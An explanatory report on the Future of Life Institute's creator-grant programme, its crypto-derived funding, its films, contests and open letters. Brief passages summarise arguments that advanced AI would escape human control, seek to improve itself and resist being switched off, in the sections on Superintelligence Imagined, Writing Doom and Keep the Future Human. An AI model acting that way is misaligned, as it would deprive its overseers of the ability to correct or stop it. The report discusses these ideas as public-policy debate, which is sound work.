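# The FLI Digital Media Accelerator and the Future of Life Institute's public communications

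## What the accelerator is, who runs it and where the money comes from

The Digital Media Accelerator is a grant programme of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that campaigns, makes grants and advises governments on risks from powerful technology. Through it, FLI pays creators (people or small teams who publish to their own audience on YouTube, TikTok, podcasts, newsletters and similar platforms) to explain the risks of advanced AI. FLI opened the programme in early 2025 and plans to spend about $1.2 million a year on it, a small share of its budget. It has published little about the programme beyond one web page.

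### FLI and its aims

Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded FLI in 2014, according to *Future of Life Institute*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. FLI's tax return for 2024 still lists all five as directors or officers. Tallinn was an early employee of Skype, and Tegmark is a professor at MIT. Tegmark signs the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) as president, and Aguirre signs it as executive director. Aguirre is also president of a sister organisation, the Future of Life Foundation.

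FLI says its mission is to steer transformative technology "towards benefiting life and away from extreme large ...". It has also worked on nuclear war and autonomous weapons, but the accelerator covers only AI, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. FLI treats both AGI and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at the same work, as sources of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It argues that companies are racing to build AGI with no way to control it, and that they should instead build "Tool AI", controllable systems that empower people rather than replace them.

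That view is contested. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026) reports that most AI experts in academia and industry find no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. FLI cites top experts who want the risk of extinction to be treated as a global priority. Both statements can be true, since the first is about how close the danger is and the second about how much attention it deserves, but a viewer of a short video may not notice the difference.

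FLI was small for its first seven years. Elon Musk paid for its first large project, a programme of academic grants in AI safety. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which collects FLI's US nonprofit tax returns (Form 990s), shows that it never spent more than $3 million in a year before 2021, and spent only $469,000 in 2020. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes FLI in that period as largely volunteer-run. FLI then received a very large gift, and by the time of its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) it had some twenty staff. The 2022 report had mentioned a podcast and an open letter as outreach. The 2023 report added work with "content creators, influencers and more", which FLI was doing before it had a programme to fund creators.

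### What FLI offers creators

On its current *Digital Media Accelerator* page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it wants creators who already have a following and an interest in AI risk, and people with compelling ideas for content that would reach new audiences. It is "especially eager" to support those who would keep discussing AI safety as part of their regular output.

FLI gives six examples of what it might fund:

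- a series of YouTube explainers on AI safety
- a channel, such as a TikTok account, for daily AI news
- a newsletter that explains new AI safety papers
- a short series on AGI and jobs from an existing account with another focus, such as education
- more coverage of AI risk from an existing channel about technology
- a podcast for general listeners on progress towards AGI

Only two of the six depend on an established account, which is slightly at odds with the preference for people who already have a following. FLI seems willing to back a new channel if the idea is good enough.

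The Future of Life Institute (FLI) must have opened the Digital Media Accelerator in the first four months of 2025, because The Inquirer dates the launch to that year and a version of the programme's page exists from April. On that page, FLI sought the same kinds of creators and gave the same six examples as it does now. It said that it took applications on a rolling basis, that the form took about 30 minutes, and that it received too many submissions to give everyone detailed feedback. The rolling deadline seems to have lasted, since *Future of Life Institute Digital Media Accelerator 2026* (Ogar, 2026), on the grants and competitions site Opportunity Desk, still listed it in July 2026. FLI now warns that reviews are taking longer than usual.

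The April 2025 page had no rule on disclosure. FLI now requires every successful applicant to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". It does not publish a standard wording or say whether a creator funded for a year must mention the support in every video or only once, for instance on a channel page. Creators funded in the first months may have had the same duty under their grant agreements, but the public terms did not impose it.

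In September 2026 FLI also announced that it was prioritising content on the industry's "race-to-replace" and how to turn towards a "pro-human path" (the language of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, one of the year's campaigns); on emerging risks, escalating harms and worrying incidents from advanced AI; and on how people might lose control of advanced systems and what would follow. These priorities are narrower and more pointed than the programme's general description, which also covers the concentration of power in Big Tech. A neutral newsletter on research papers would still qualify under the programme's examples, but it would presumably have lower priority than a series about losing control of AI.

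In its published terms, FLI neither reserves a right to read or approve scripts nor promises to stay out of them. It can still shape content by choosing whom to pay and announcing priority topics, and it does both openly. Whether it also comments on drafts would depend on the application form's questions and the individual agreements. Other programmes in the field have publicly set firmer conditions. For example, the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators that closed with an event in Berkeley in 2026, required 60% of a fellow's content during those weeks to deal with AI's impact on society. FLI's terms include no such quota.

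### How many grants, and to whom

Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the accelerator had funded 30 projects by April 2026. The newspaper also found an application form on which FLI said it planned to spend $100,000 a month. If FLI kept to that plan for the first twelve months or so, the average project received around $40,000. This estimate is rough because actual spending may have differed from the plan, and new programmes often start slowly.

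One documented grant is close to the average. Petr Lebedev, a physicist who used to work for the large science channel Veritasium, runs a YouTube channel called SciencePetr, with about 40,000 subscribers. In a 2026 appeal for funds on Manifund, a site where people raise money for charitable projects, Lebedev listed $35,000 from FLI "via the Digital Media Incubator", by which he almost certainly meant the accelerator. He also listed $120,000 from BlueDot for three videos that promote its courses. FLI's grant is less than a third of that amount, so SciencePetr can hardly count as an FLI production. Lebedev wants to make 12 to 18 videos a year with a team of contract editors and animators, so $35,000 would not fund the channel for long.

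This appears to be the only accelerator grant for which both the recipient and the amount are public. FLI lists no grantees on the accelerator's page. It discloses more about its institutional grants, though its *2024 Grants* page only "highlights some" of that year's awards, with a description of each. For the other 29 or so accelerator projects, the public depends on creators to follow the disclosure rule and on viewers to notice the disclosures. People outside FLI can't check whether creators follow the rule without knowing who received grants.

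### The Buterin gift

The money for all this comes largely from Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. According to Fortune (2021), the anonymous creator of Shiba Inu coin, a joke currency, said that he had given Buterin half of all the coins in existence in August 2020, on the theory that the currency would thrive as long as Buterin did not sell. Buterin had not asked for the coins, which became very valuable. In 2021 he gave large amounts away, including to FLI. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, values FLI's share at $665.8 million, which is consistent with the $670.5 million in contributions from all donors on FLI's tax return for that year.

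The $665.8 million is a paper value, the number of coins multiplied by the market price. Large sales lower that price. When Buterin gave a tenth of all Shiba Inu coins to a Covid relief fund for India in May 2021, the price fell by 33%, and FLI faced the same problem in selling its own coins for dollars. It recorded a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and ended the year with net assets of $537.1 million. Buterin has said that FLI realised roughly $500 million, which is consistent with those figures.

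FLI did not hold the money for long. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023 record $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations in 2022 and investment losses of $150.8 million. Together, these took about half a billion dollars off the balance sheet, and FLI had $11.6 million left at the end of the year. The annual report for 2022 shows very little of this. It gives $4.4 million as spending on "FLI activities" and presents five selected grants that add up to about $3.7 million, or 1% of what FLI granted. These figures are correct as labelled, but they don't reveal the size of the outflow.

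### Where the 2022 grants went

Half of the $372.7 million can be traced to two organisations related to FLI. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a database for grant seekers, lists $162,587,667 to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25,025,000 to establish and fund the Future of Life Foundation. The recipients' own returns show that both grants were made in 2022. Siviq, another site that republishes nonprofit filings, has Lightcone's return for that year, with contributions of exactly $162,587,667, all from related organisations. Cause IQ shows the Future of Life Foundation receiving exactly $25,025,000 in the same year. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, which cannot be right because together they are four times what FLI spent that year.

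The two grants come to $187.6 million. Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* counts five FLI grants in 2022, and the others on these lists that could be among them are small grants to a news project, a biodiversity platform and a fellowship scheme. Intellispect dates a further $10 million grant, to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, to 2021. About $180 million of the 2022 total, nearly half, therefore has no recipient in these databases, more likely because the extract is incomplete than because of concealment.

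Lightcone now funds FLI. In 2022 its board consisted of Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn, four of FLI's five directors. It received $112.6 million in publicly traded securities, gave $10 million to a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation whose grants it advises on, and ended the year with $147.7 million.

Three years later the money went the other way. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, whose auditors' report is dated June 2026, show a $45.2 million grant from Lightcone to FLI. One donor supplied 99% of FLI's revenue, and all other contributors together gave about $37,000. FLI spent $46.2 million and finished the year with net assets of $4.3 million, enough for about five weeks at that rate.

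FLI describes the arrangement differently. Its current *Finances* page says that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between its income and its spending. The term means money that an organisation chooses to hold and draw on over years, though no donor requires it to. FLI has only $4.3 million on its own books, so it must be referring to a reserve held elsewhere, in Lightcone and perhaps in other related bodies. An earlier version of the *Finances* page had a similar discrepancy on a smaller scale. It put 2024 income from individual and new donors at $85,000, while the audited figure for all contributions was $21.1 million. Nearly all of the difference is donated investments, presumably also from Lightcone.

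Lightcone's opening funds came from FLI when almost everything FLI owned traced back to Buterin's cryptocurrency gift. Lightcone may have earned returns or found other donors since then, so it is safer to say that the accelerator's budget came mainly from that gift than that Buterin is paying for it. He does not direct the accelerator. FLI states that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and his public criticism of FLI in 2026 suggests the same.

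FLI also refuses donations from Big Tech and from any company that seeks to build AGI, naming Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples, although Musk was an early donor. It takes no government money. Tallinn has donated to FLI, is one of its five directors, and was an early investor in Anthropic, as the Inquirer notes. FLI used to state on its finances page that donors do not influence its positions, with Tallinn as the exception. It now says that he takes part in decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as every other director. The ban on company donations does not cover directors' own investments, so the public has to rely on the conflict-of-interest policy for those.

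This gives FLI unusual freedom. Its auditors record no fundraising activity in 2025, and no technology company or government can threaten to withdraw support. But no outside donor reviews the accelerator's results before renewing the money either. The decision about whether it is worth continuing rests largely with the people who hold the reserve.

### The accelerator's share of the budget

At $100,000 a month, the accelerator would cost $1.2 million a year, about 2.6% of FLI's spending in 2025. That spending had grown very quickly. The table gives figures in millions of dollars from the 2025 accounts and the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for the previous two years.

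| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |
| Grants to charitable organisations | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Marketing and communications | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Payroll | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Contracts and awards | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Net assets at year end | 1.2 | 5.1 | 4.3 |

Total spending rose to more than two and a half times its 2024 level, and spending on marketing and communications, which FLI calls "media and outreach" on its website, roughly tripled. Most of the increase in marketing spending went to things other than the accelerator. Even if the whole $1.2 million fell under marketing, it would be about a fifth of the $5.8 million spent there and less than a third of the increase.

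FLI's accounts do not show which spending line includes the accelerator's grants. The largest line is for charitable organisations, and most YouTubers are not charities. "Contracts and awards" seems a more likely line for payments to individuals. The planned $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, would be well over half of that line's 2025 total. FLI could equally have recorded the payments as marketing, or split them between lines according to the form of each agreement. The published figures are not detailed enough to confirm that FLI spent the planned amount.

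## Films, podcast and contests before and alongside the accelerator

FLI paid for films and videos long before it opened the accelerator. The best known is *Slaughterbots* (2017), about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement. FLI has also run a podcast, held contests with cash prizes and worked directly with YouTube channels.

### Slaughterbots

*Slaughterbots* lasts just under eight minutes. In a scene styled as a product launch, the head of a fictional arms company demonstrates a palm-sized drone on a mannequin. The drone has face recognition and a small explosive charge. He tells the audience that a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against members of the US Congress and student activists. At the end, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warns that the technologies in the film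 already exist.

The idea for the film came from Russell. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that campaigners were failing to get their view of the risk across to the public or to officials. A senior US defence official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the malevolent computer in the Terminator films, but that was not his worry. Russell wanted to show that one person could launch any number of such weapons, which would make them weapons of mass destruction. He wrote a one-page treatment, but little of it survived. The production company, Space Digital, wrote the script and invented the sales pitch. FLI provided the money once the script was roughly agreed. Others had therefore worked out the message, but FLI already shared it, having led an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015. Russell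 did not say what the film cost.

The film premiered in Geneva in November 2017 at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the UN discusses such arms. Russell recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that many of his colleagues in AI thought the film's sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador angrily asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

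FLI released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, shortly before another CCW conference. FLI again hired the producers of the original, by then called Space Film & VFX. The sequel's policy message was more precise than the original's. According to FLI's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021), the film followed the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wanted a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A third video, *Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them* (2025), came out that March, around the time the accelerator opened.

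FLI's *Communications* page credits the first two films with more than 75 million combined views. Nearly all of these were for the original, which had more than 70 million views across several social media platforms by the end of 2018, according to *Drone Swarms*, a US government publication. Some platforms count a view after a few seconds, so far fewer than 75 million people may have watched either film to the end, though the audience was still very large for a film about arms control.

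### The dispute over the scenario

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, attacked the film in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), which his think tank CNAS also posted in part, he wrote that it worked well as propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban. He did not dispute that someone could build the drones. His objection was to four further assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes:

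- governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction
- no effective defence against them exists
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists
- terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to fanciful. The US government was already working on ways to jam, net and shoot down small drones, and he said chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also argued that a ban would not help against terrorists, who could turn hobby drones into crude weapons whatever states agreed to.

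Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018, with Tegmark, Aguirre and Ariel Conn. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, and argued that the history of arms control contradicted Scharre's view that a ban would be useless. Russell had explained the reasoning to Crowder a month earlier. He said that someone with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, and that autonomy only becomes necessary with tens of thousands, which have to be mass-produced. A treaty can prevent that mass production, he argued. He added that anyone can look up how to make a chemical weapon, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has kept large quantities off the market.

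This answers Scharre's point about terrorists fairly well, because Russell did not expect a treaty to stop small attacks. It gives less support to the claims that states would mass-produce such drones without a treaty and that defences would fail. Russell said only, about defences, that he knew of none that would work against large swarms, and that using drones to fight drones would mean stationing them almost everywhere. Scharre told Breaking Defense (*Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, 2019) that the incentive to invest in countermeasures would grow with the threat.

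In his last contribution to the exchange, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre expected armed groups to carry out larger drone attacks, with more autonomy and eventually with swarms, but he still doubted that these would reach the scale of mass destruction. Events since then have partly supported each side, though nobody has yet carried out a massacre like the ones in the film. Russell cites a UN report that Turkish Kargu-2 drones autonomously hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, three years after the Russian ambassador's outburst. But activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones have struck independently in select instances, not that such use is widespread.

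### The UN talks

Nine years after the premiere, the CCW still has no treaty on autonomous weapons. Its conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but did not settle whether it will be legally binding. The convention's 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night of talks on the text. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 in the morning the reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had also been removed. The United States had asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were among the others that resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats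 cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Tegmark called the result an "empty agreement".

Neither the majority's support for a treaty nor the failure to get one can be attributed to a film. The UN talks began in 2014, three years before *Slaughterbots*. When Russell addressed them in 2015, he found that his case pleased the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not the Americans or the British, who were still resisting a treaty in 2026. States that favour a treaty have also heard from the Red Cross, the UN secretary-general, disarmament campaigners and, lately, the Pope, and they have watched drones change the war in Ukraine. The film more plausibly affected press coverage. Russell's impression is that stills from it gradually began to replace pictures of Terminators in articles about autonomous weapons, which is close to what he set out to achieve.

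### The podcast

The Future of Life Institute Podcast consists of long interviews, which FLI publishes as audio and video, with transcripts for many episodes. Lucas Perry hosted it for several years, and Gus Docker later took over. FLI says the podcast hosted more than 100 leading figures over five years. Some episodes, such as *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), directly support FLI's campaigns. Perry also interviewed Scharre for FLI's AI Alignment Podcast and asked him whether he saw AI as an existential risk.

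The podcast's audience is much smaller than the widely cited figure of 17 million views, which covers FLI's whole YouTube channel, including its films. The podcast's own playlist has closer to 1 million. Neither figure includes people who listen on Spotify, Apple Podcasts and similar services, so the full audience is larger than the playlist figure, but it would take a great many listeners to make up the difference of 16 million. An hour-long interview also takes longer to watch than a short film, so a million podcast views may represent more viewing time than several million views of a short film.

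### The Worldbuilding Contest

In January 2022, less than two months after the *Slaughterbots* sequel, FLI launched a contest for hopeful visions of the future. Entrants had to describe a world in 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years, no major war or global catastrophe had happened, and the future looked bright. They also had to assume that the US, the EU and China had kept an uneasy balance of power.

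To enter, each team had to submit a timeline with at least two events for every year from 2022, two short stories about a day in someone's life, answers to more than a dozen questions, and an original piece of art, music or video. The questions included how the world had kept AGI safe and under control, and how it had avoided an arms race.

*FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, posted on the EA Forum, gave four reasons for the project. FLI wanted to encourage more positive thinking about the future, gather policy ideas, find new collaborators and develop better messages. The last reason is in tension with FLI's own films. FLI argued that depicting risks vividly, "as dystopic films do", can make people react to the mere possibility of a bad outcome and ignore its probability, and that they may then oppose the technology altogether. The usual remedy is to pair a warning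 with a positive message, but FLI found positive messages hard to write because so few people had worked out what a good future with AGI would contain.

Several commenters on the forum objected to the rules. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and so thought no plausible story could be set in a world that still looked so familiar five years after AGI. An organiser replied that the aim was a scenario that was interesting but "not too interesting", and that a fast transition was not guaranteed. Another commenter compared the contest to asking for optimistic stories about Covid in January 2020. The commenter argued that writers would have imagined a milder virus and better vaccines, which no government could choose, and that policies based on those stories would have failed. The commenter advised starting from a realistic world and showing which actions would improve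 it, however difficult they were.

This is a serious problem for a contest meant to inspire policy, but less so for one meant to change how people feel about the future. FLI wanted its contest to do both. One participant in the discussion later entered and reached the final, but admitted to "playing on easy mode" in some respects.

The contest drew 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page. FLI chose 20 finalists. It had announced a first prize of $20,000, two second prizes of $10,000 each, five third prizes of $2,000 each and ten fourth prizes of $1,000 each, with up to $10,000 more at the judges' discretion. These add up to $70,000 at most, so the advertised total of more than $100,000 must have included something else. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that a team of seven academics from two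 research centres in Cambridge won one of the second prizes. They imagined a world called Core Central, with a single central AGI system in a governing role.

FLI had considered asking screenwriters and film-makers to turn the winning worlds into fiction. Instead, it produced *Imagine A World*, a podcast series with an episode on each of the eight top entries. FLI was careful not to endorse any of them.

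### Superintelligence Imagined

FLI's next creative contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, returned to the subject of risk. From 31 May to 31 August 2024, FLI invited entries that would help an audience of the entrant's choice answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" Entrants could use any format, from infographics to video games, but had little choice of conclusion because FLI had already given much of the answer in the brief. FLI argued there that if people create agents more capable than themselves in every way, they should expect to lose control by default.

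A panel of nine judges scored more than 180 entries. FLI had planned five prizes of $10,000, but it was so impressed by *Writing Doom*, a short film by the British film-maker Suzy Shepherd, that it added a grand prize of $20,000, bringing the total to $70,000. Seven runners-up received a place on the website but no money.

*Writing Doom* is set in the writers' room of a television series whose next villain is to be a superintelligent AI. The writers do not see how a computer could be much of a threat, and a newcomer with a background in machine learning argues with them about what such a system would want and why nobody could simply switch it off. The setup works well because the sceptics can raise the objections a viewer is likely to have. Unlike *Slaughterbots*, the film also leaves room for disagreement. It runs for 27 minutes and has had about half a million views on YouTube, which makes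 it cheap per minute watched if the prize is taken as its cost. Shepherd seems to have spent less than $20,000 in cash, not counting the value of her own time.

The other winners included a set of magazine covers from the future, a graphic novel with a discussion guide for schools, a multimedia story by the German novelist Karl von Wendt, and an explainer by a youth-led science studio in Asia. The Canadian YouTuber Dr Waku won with an interview with Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and said that Bengio would probably not have taken part without the competition. Some of the other work depended less on the contest. The anonymous creator of *Lethal Intelligence Guide*, an 80-minute animated film that earned an honourable mention, had made part of it before the contest opened.

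In their published comments, the judges mostly discussed how easily an ordinary person would watch, read or play the entry. They repeatedly asked for shorter videos, and one said Dr Waku's interview would probably be much more effective as a series of short clips. The success of *Writing Doom* suggests length matters less when the writing is good.

### The Keep the Future Human contest

In 2025, with the accelerator already open, FLI offered more than $100,000 in prizes for work based on Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, which argues against building AGI and superintelligence. Entrants had until 30 November to submit writing, videos, games, workshops or policy proposals.

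The message was more tightly defined than in either earlier contest. Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest* page called for work that engaged with the essay's key ideas, brought them to more people and motivated real-world action. Aguirre and his colleagues at FLI were to judge the entries, and the first criterion was an understanding of the essay. Someone who understood the essay but disagreed with it could presumably still enter, but would have had trouble meeting the contest's aims.

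FLI also worked harder to find entrants. Its EA Forum announcement offered a $30 Amazon voucher for each person referred who completed a sincere submission, and free merchandise for everyone who registered. FLI said the contest's impact depended on "getting it seen by the right people", a common difficulty with prizes.

### Work with YouTube channels

Collaborations with established channels avoid much of that difficulty, and they are the accelerator's closest forerunner. FLI has worked this way with channels including Pindex, which makes educational videos. Each channel brings its own subscribers and knows what they will watch, while FLI provides money, a subject and access to experts.

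FLI's *Communications* page features five videos from 2025 that FLI made alone or with other creators, but it doesn't specify which were collaborations or what any of them cost. *Scientists Graded AI Companies On Safety … It Went Badly* came out in August, five weeks after FLI published the summer edition of its AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies. The video is almost certainly about that index, which would mean FLI was using video to publicise its own research. *Lethal AI Guide*, from September, appears to be by the creator who earned an honourable mention in Superintelligence Imagined the year before. If so, FLI also found a future partner through the contest.

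These collaborations are not clearly separate from the accelerator. Siliconversations, a channel with about two million views on its AI safety videos, has reportedly also received FLI money, but it is not clear under which arrangement.

### Commissions, prizes and advance funding

For a creator, the main practical difference between these methods is who carries the risk. A production company with a commission knows it will be paid. The funder can read the script first, as FLI could with *Slaughterbots*, and ask for changes. The funder gets a finished film on a subject it chose, but then has to find viewers, and the commissioned work ends once the film is finished.

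A prize contest shifts the risk to the entrants. FLI could look at all of the 180 or so entries to Superintelligence Imagined before spending anything on prizes, and it paid for six. The other entrants worked for nothing. This is a good bargain for FLI and a good way to discover someone like Shepherd, but it suits people who have savings, a day job or a half-finished project, because few professionals can turn down paid work for a one-in-thirty chance of $10,000.

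A grant paid in advance lets a creator hire an editor or give up other work. It can also fund a series, whereas a prize rewards a single piece. The average accelerator grant is around $40,000, twice the grand prize that *Writing Doom* won. But FLI has to judge creators by their past work and plans, and it loses the money if the videos turn out badly or nobody watches them. Videos by creators with an existing audience are more likely to be watched, which may be why FLI prefers such creators.

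## Open letters and campaigns from 2023 to 2026

FLI has published open letters since 2015, and it wrote most of the early ones for specialists. Its *FLI Open Letters* page lists appeals by or to AI researchers, roboticists, economists and health professionals. Since 2023 FLI has increasingly addressed the general public, and its central demand has grown from a six-month pause to a ban with no end date.

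### The pause letter

FLI's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter proposed that the laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. It also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output and liability for harm caused by AI.

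Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the letter became public a week later, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May, the letter had 27,565, according to a copy the Future of Life Institute made that day. The total is now 31,810, so nearly nine in ten signatories signed in the first six weeks. FLI's letter against autonomous weapons has slightly more signatures, at 34,378.

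Most of the prominent signatories were academics, such as Bengio, Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The signatories also included three DeepMind researchers, one of whom was FLI's Krakovna, and the chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

FLI argued in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that AI companies probably wanted a pause but feared falling behind, and that a joint public commitment would remove that pressure. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. But those biologists worked mostly in universities and had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

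No laboratory paused. Musk, who had predicted that the leading developers would ignore the letter, started his own AI company that year. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that FLI had failed to secure a pause but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter had damaged its organisers' credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation they needed.

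FLI claimed a larger effect in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). It said the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", and pointed to hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. The letter probably helped, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed many people, and the EU had proposed its law in 2021. The letter's clearest direct effect on an institution was modest. By FLI's account, UNESCO used it to urge member states to move faster on the organization's AI ethics principles.

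A year after the letter, Aguirre had given up on voluntary restraint. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up, and that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside". He appealed to lawmakers instead, which made Hoffman's criticism less important because they can act without the developers' goodwill.

The idea of a pause has since come up again within the AI industry. Anthropic raised it again on 4 June 2026, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), and the Future of Life Institute told its newsletter readers that summer that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for a way to slow down. The Internet Governance Project criticized the idea, noting that people are still around three years after the pause letter and that unemployment remains low. FLI's letter did not predict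 disaster by 2026, so this is a fair reply only to people who did.

### The objection about present harms

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. The letter's first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the risks of large language models. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and set priorities that benefited FLI's supporters. She said that ignoring existing harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

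All four then issued a joint statement, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through DAIR, Gebru's research institute. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They placed responsibility on the people and companies that deploy AI, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They also tied FLI to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduced, they associated FLI with a future of "radically enhanced posthumans" who colonise space.

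Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the letter, had a different complaint. She told Reuters that AI can worsen existential threats without reaching human-level intelligence, for instance by influencing decisions about nuclear war or climate change.

Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper to support one sentence did not imply that its authors endorsed the letter. FLI said in its FAQs that bias, misinformation, job losses and concentrated economic power were also deeply concerning. It said it had supported work on these problems, including the EU's AI Act and action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI.

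This shows that FLI did not ignore present harms, but it doesn't fully answer Mitchell's point about which risks get attention. An organisation can care about two problems while its publicity promotes only one. Mitchell also objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. FLI had a better answer to this objection, which was to limit the amount of computation used in training.

FLI changed its approach. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice that addressed "both present harms and emerging threats" and asked for three specific US policies. Its 2026 campaigns gave much more attention to present harms.

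### Keep the Future Human

Aguirre set out FLI's long-term case in *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025, around the time the accelerator opened. He argues that governments should "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He defines AGI more narrowly than most people do, as a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. Each property can be useful by itself, but he says the combination would let AI replace people outright.

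Aguirre argues that nobody could reliably control such a system, because nobody could understand or predict it, and it would have reasons to improve itself. Some companies hope to solve this by having each generation of AI align the next. He compares this plan to a fern persuading a first-grader to look after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors, who would care about the fern about as much as he would have without the instructions.

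He also thinks AGI would be dangerous even if it obeyed its owners. A few companies could gain enormous power, weapons would become easier to develop, and a country that feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage might go to war to prevent it.

Aguirre's alternative is "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties or stays under guaranteed human control. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, while a system that answers questions on any subject can be general and capable but passive. Aguirre expects such tools to deliver most of what people want from AGI. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, but argues that people can wait for benefits and cannot undo a catastrophe. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how long the wait would be, and someone who is already seriously ill may reasonably disagree with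 it.

Aguirre proposes four measures, and puts numbers on the first two:

- Companies would report the computation behind every model above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total, or 10¹⁸ per second in use.
- Governments would cap the total at 10²⁷ operations, more than any system had used at the time, and the speed at 10²⁰ per second.
- Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for harm even without fault, unless they could show that a system was safe, weak, narrow or passive.
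- Regulators would license models in tiers, and demand quantitative safety guarantees before anyone built the most capable ones.

The caps are mainly a barrier to superintelligence. Aguirre admits that they are unlikely to stop AGI unless governments set them very low, so he relies on liability and licensing to stop it. He thinks the caps are enforceable because very few companies make advanced chips, and those chips could carry locks that stop them working without a current licence.

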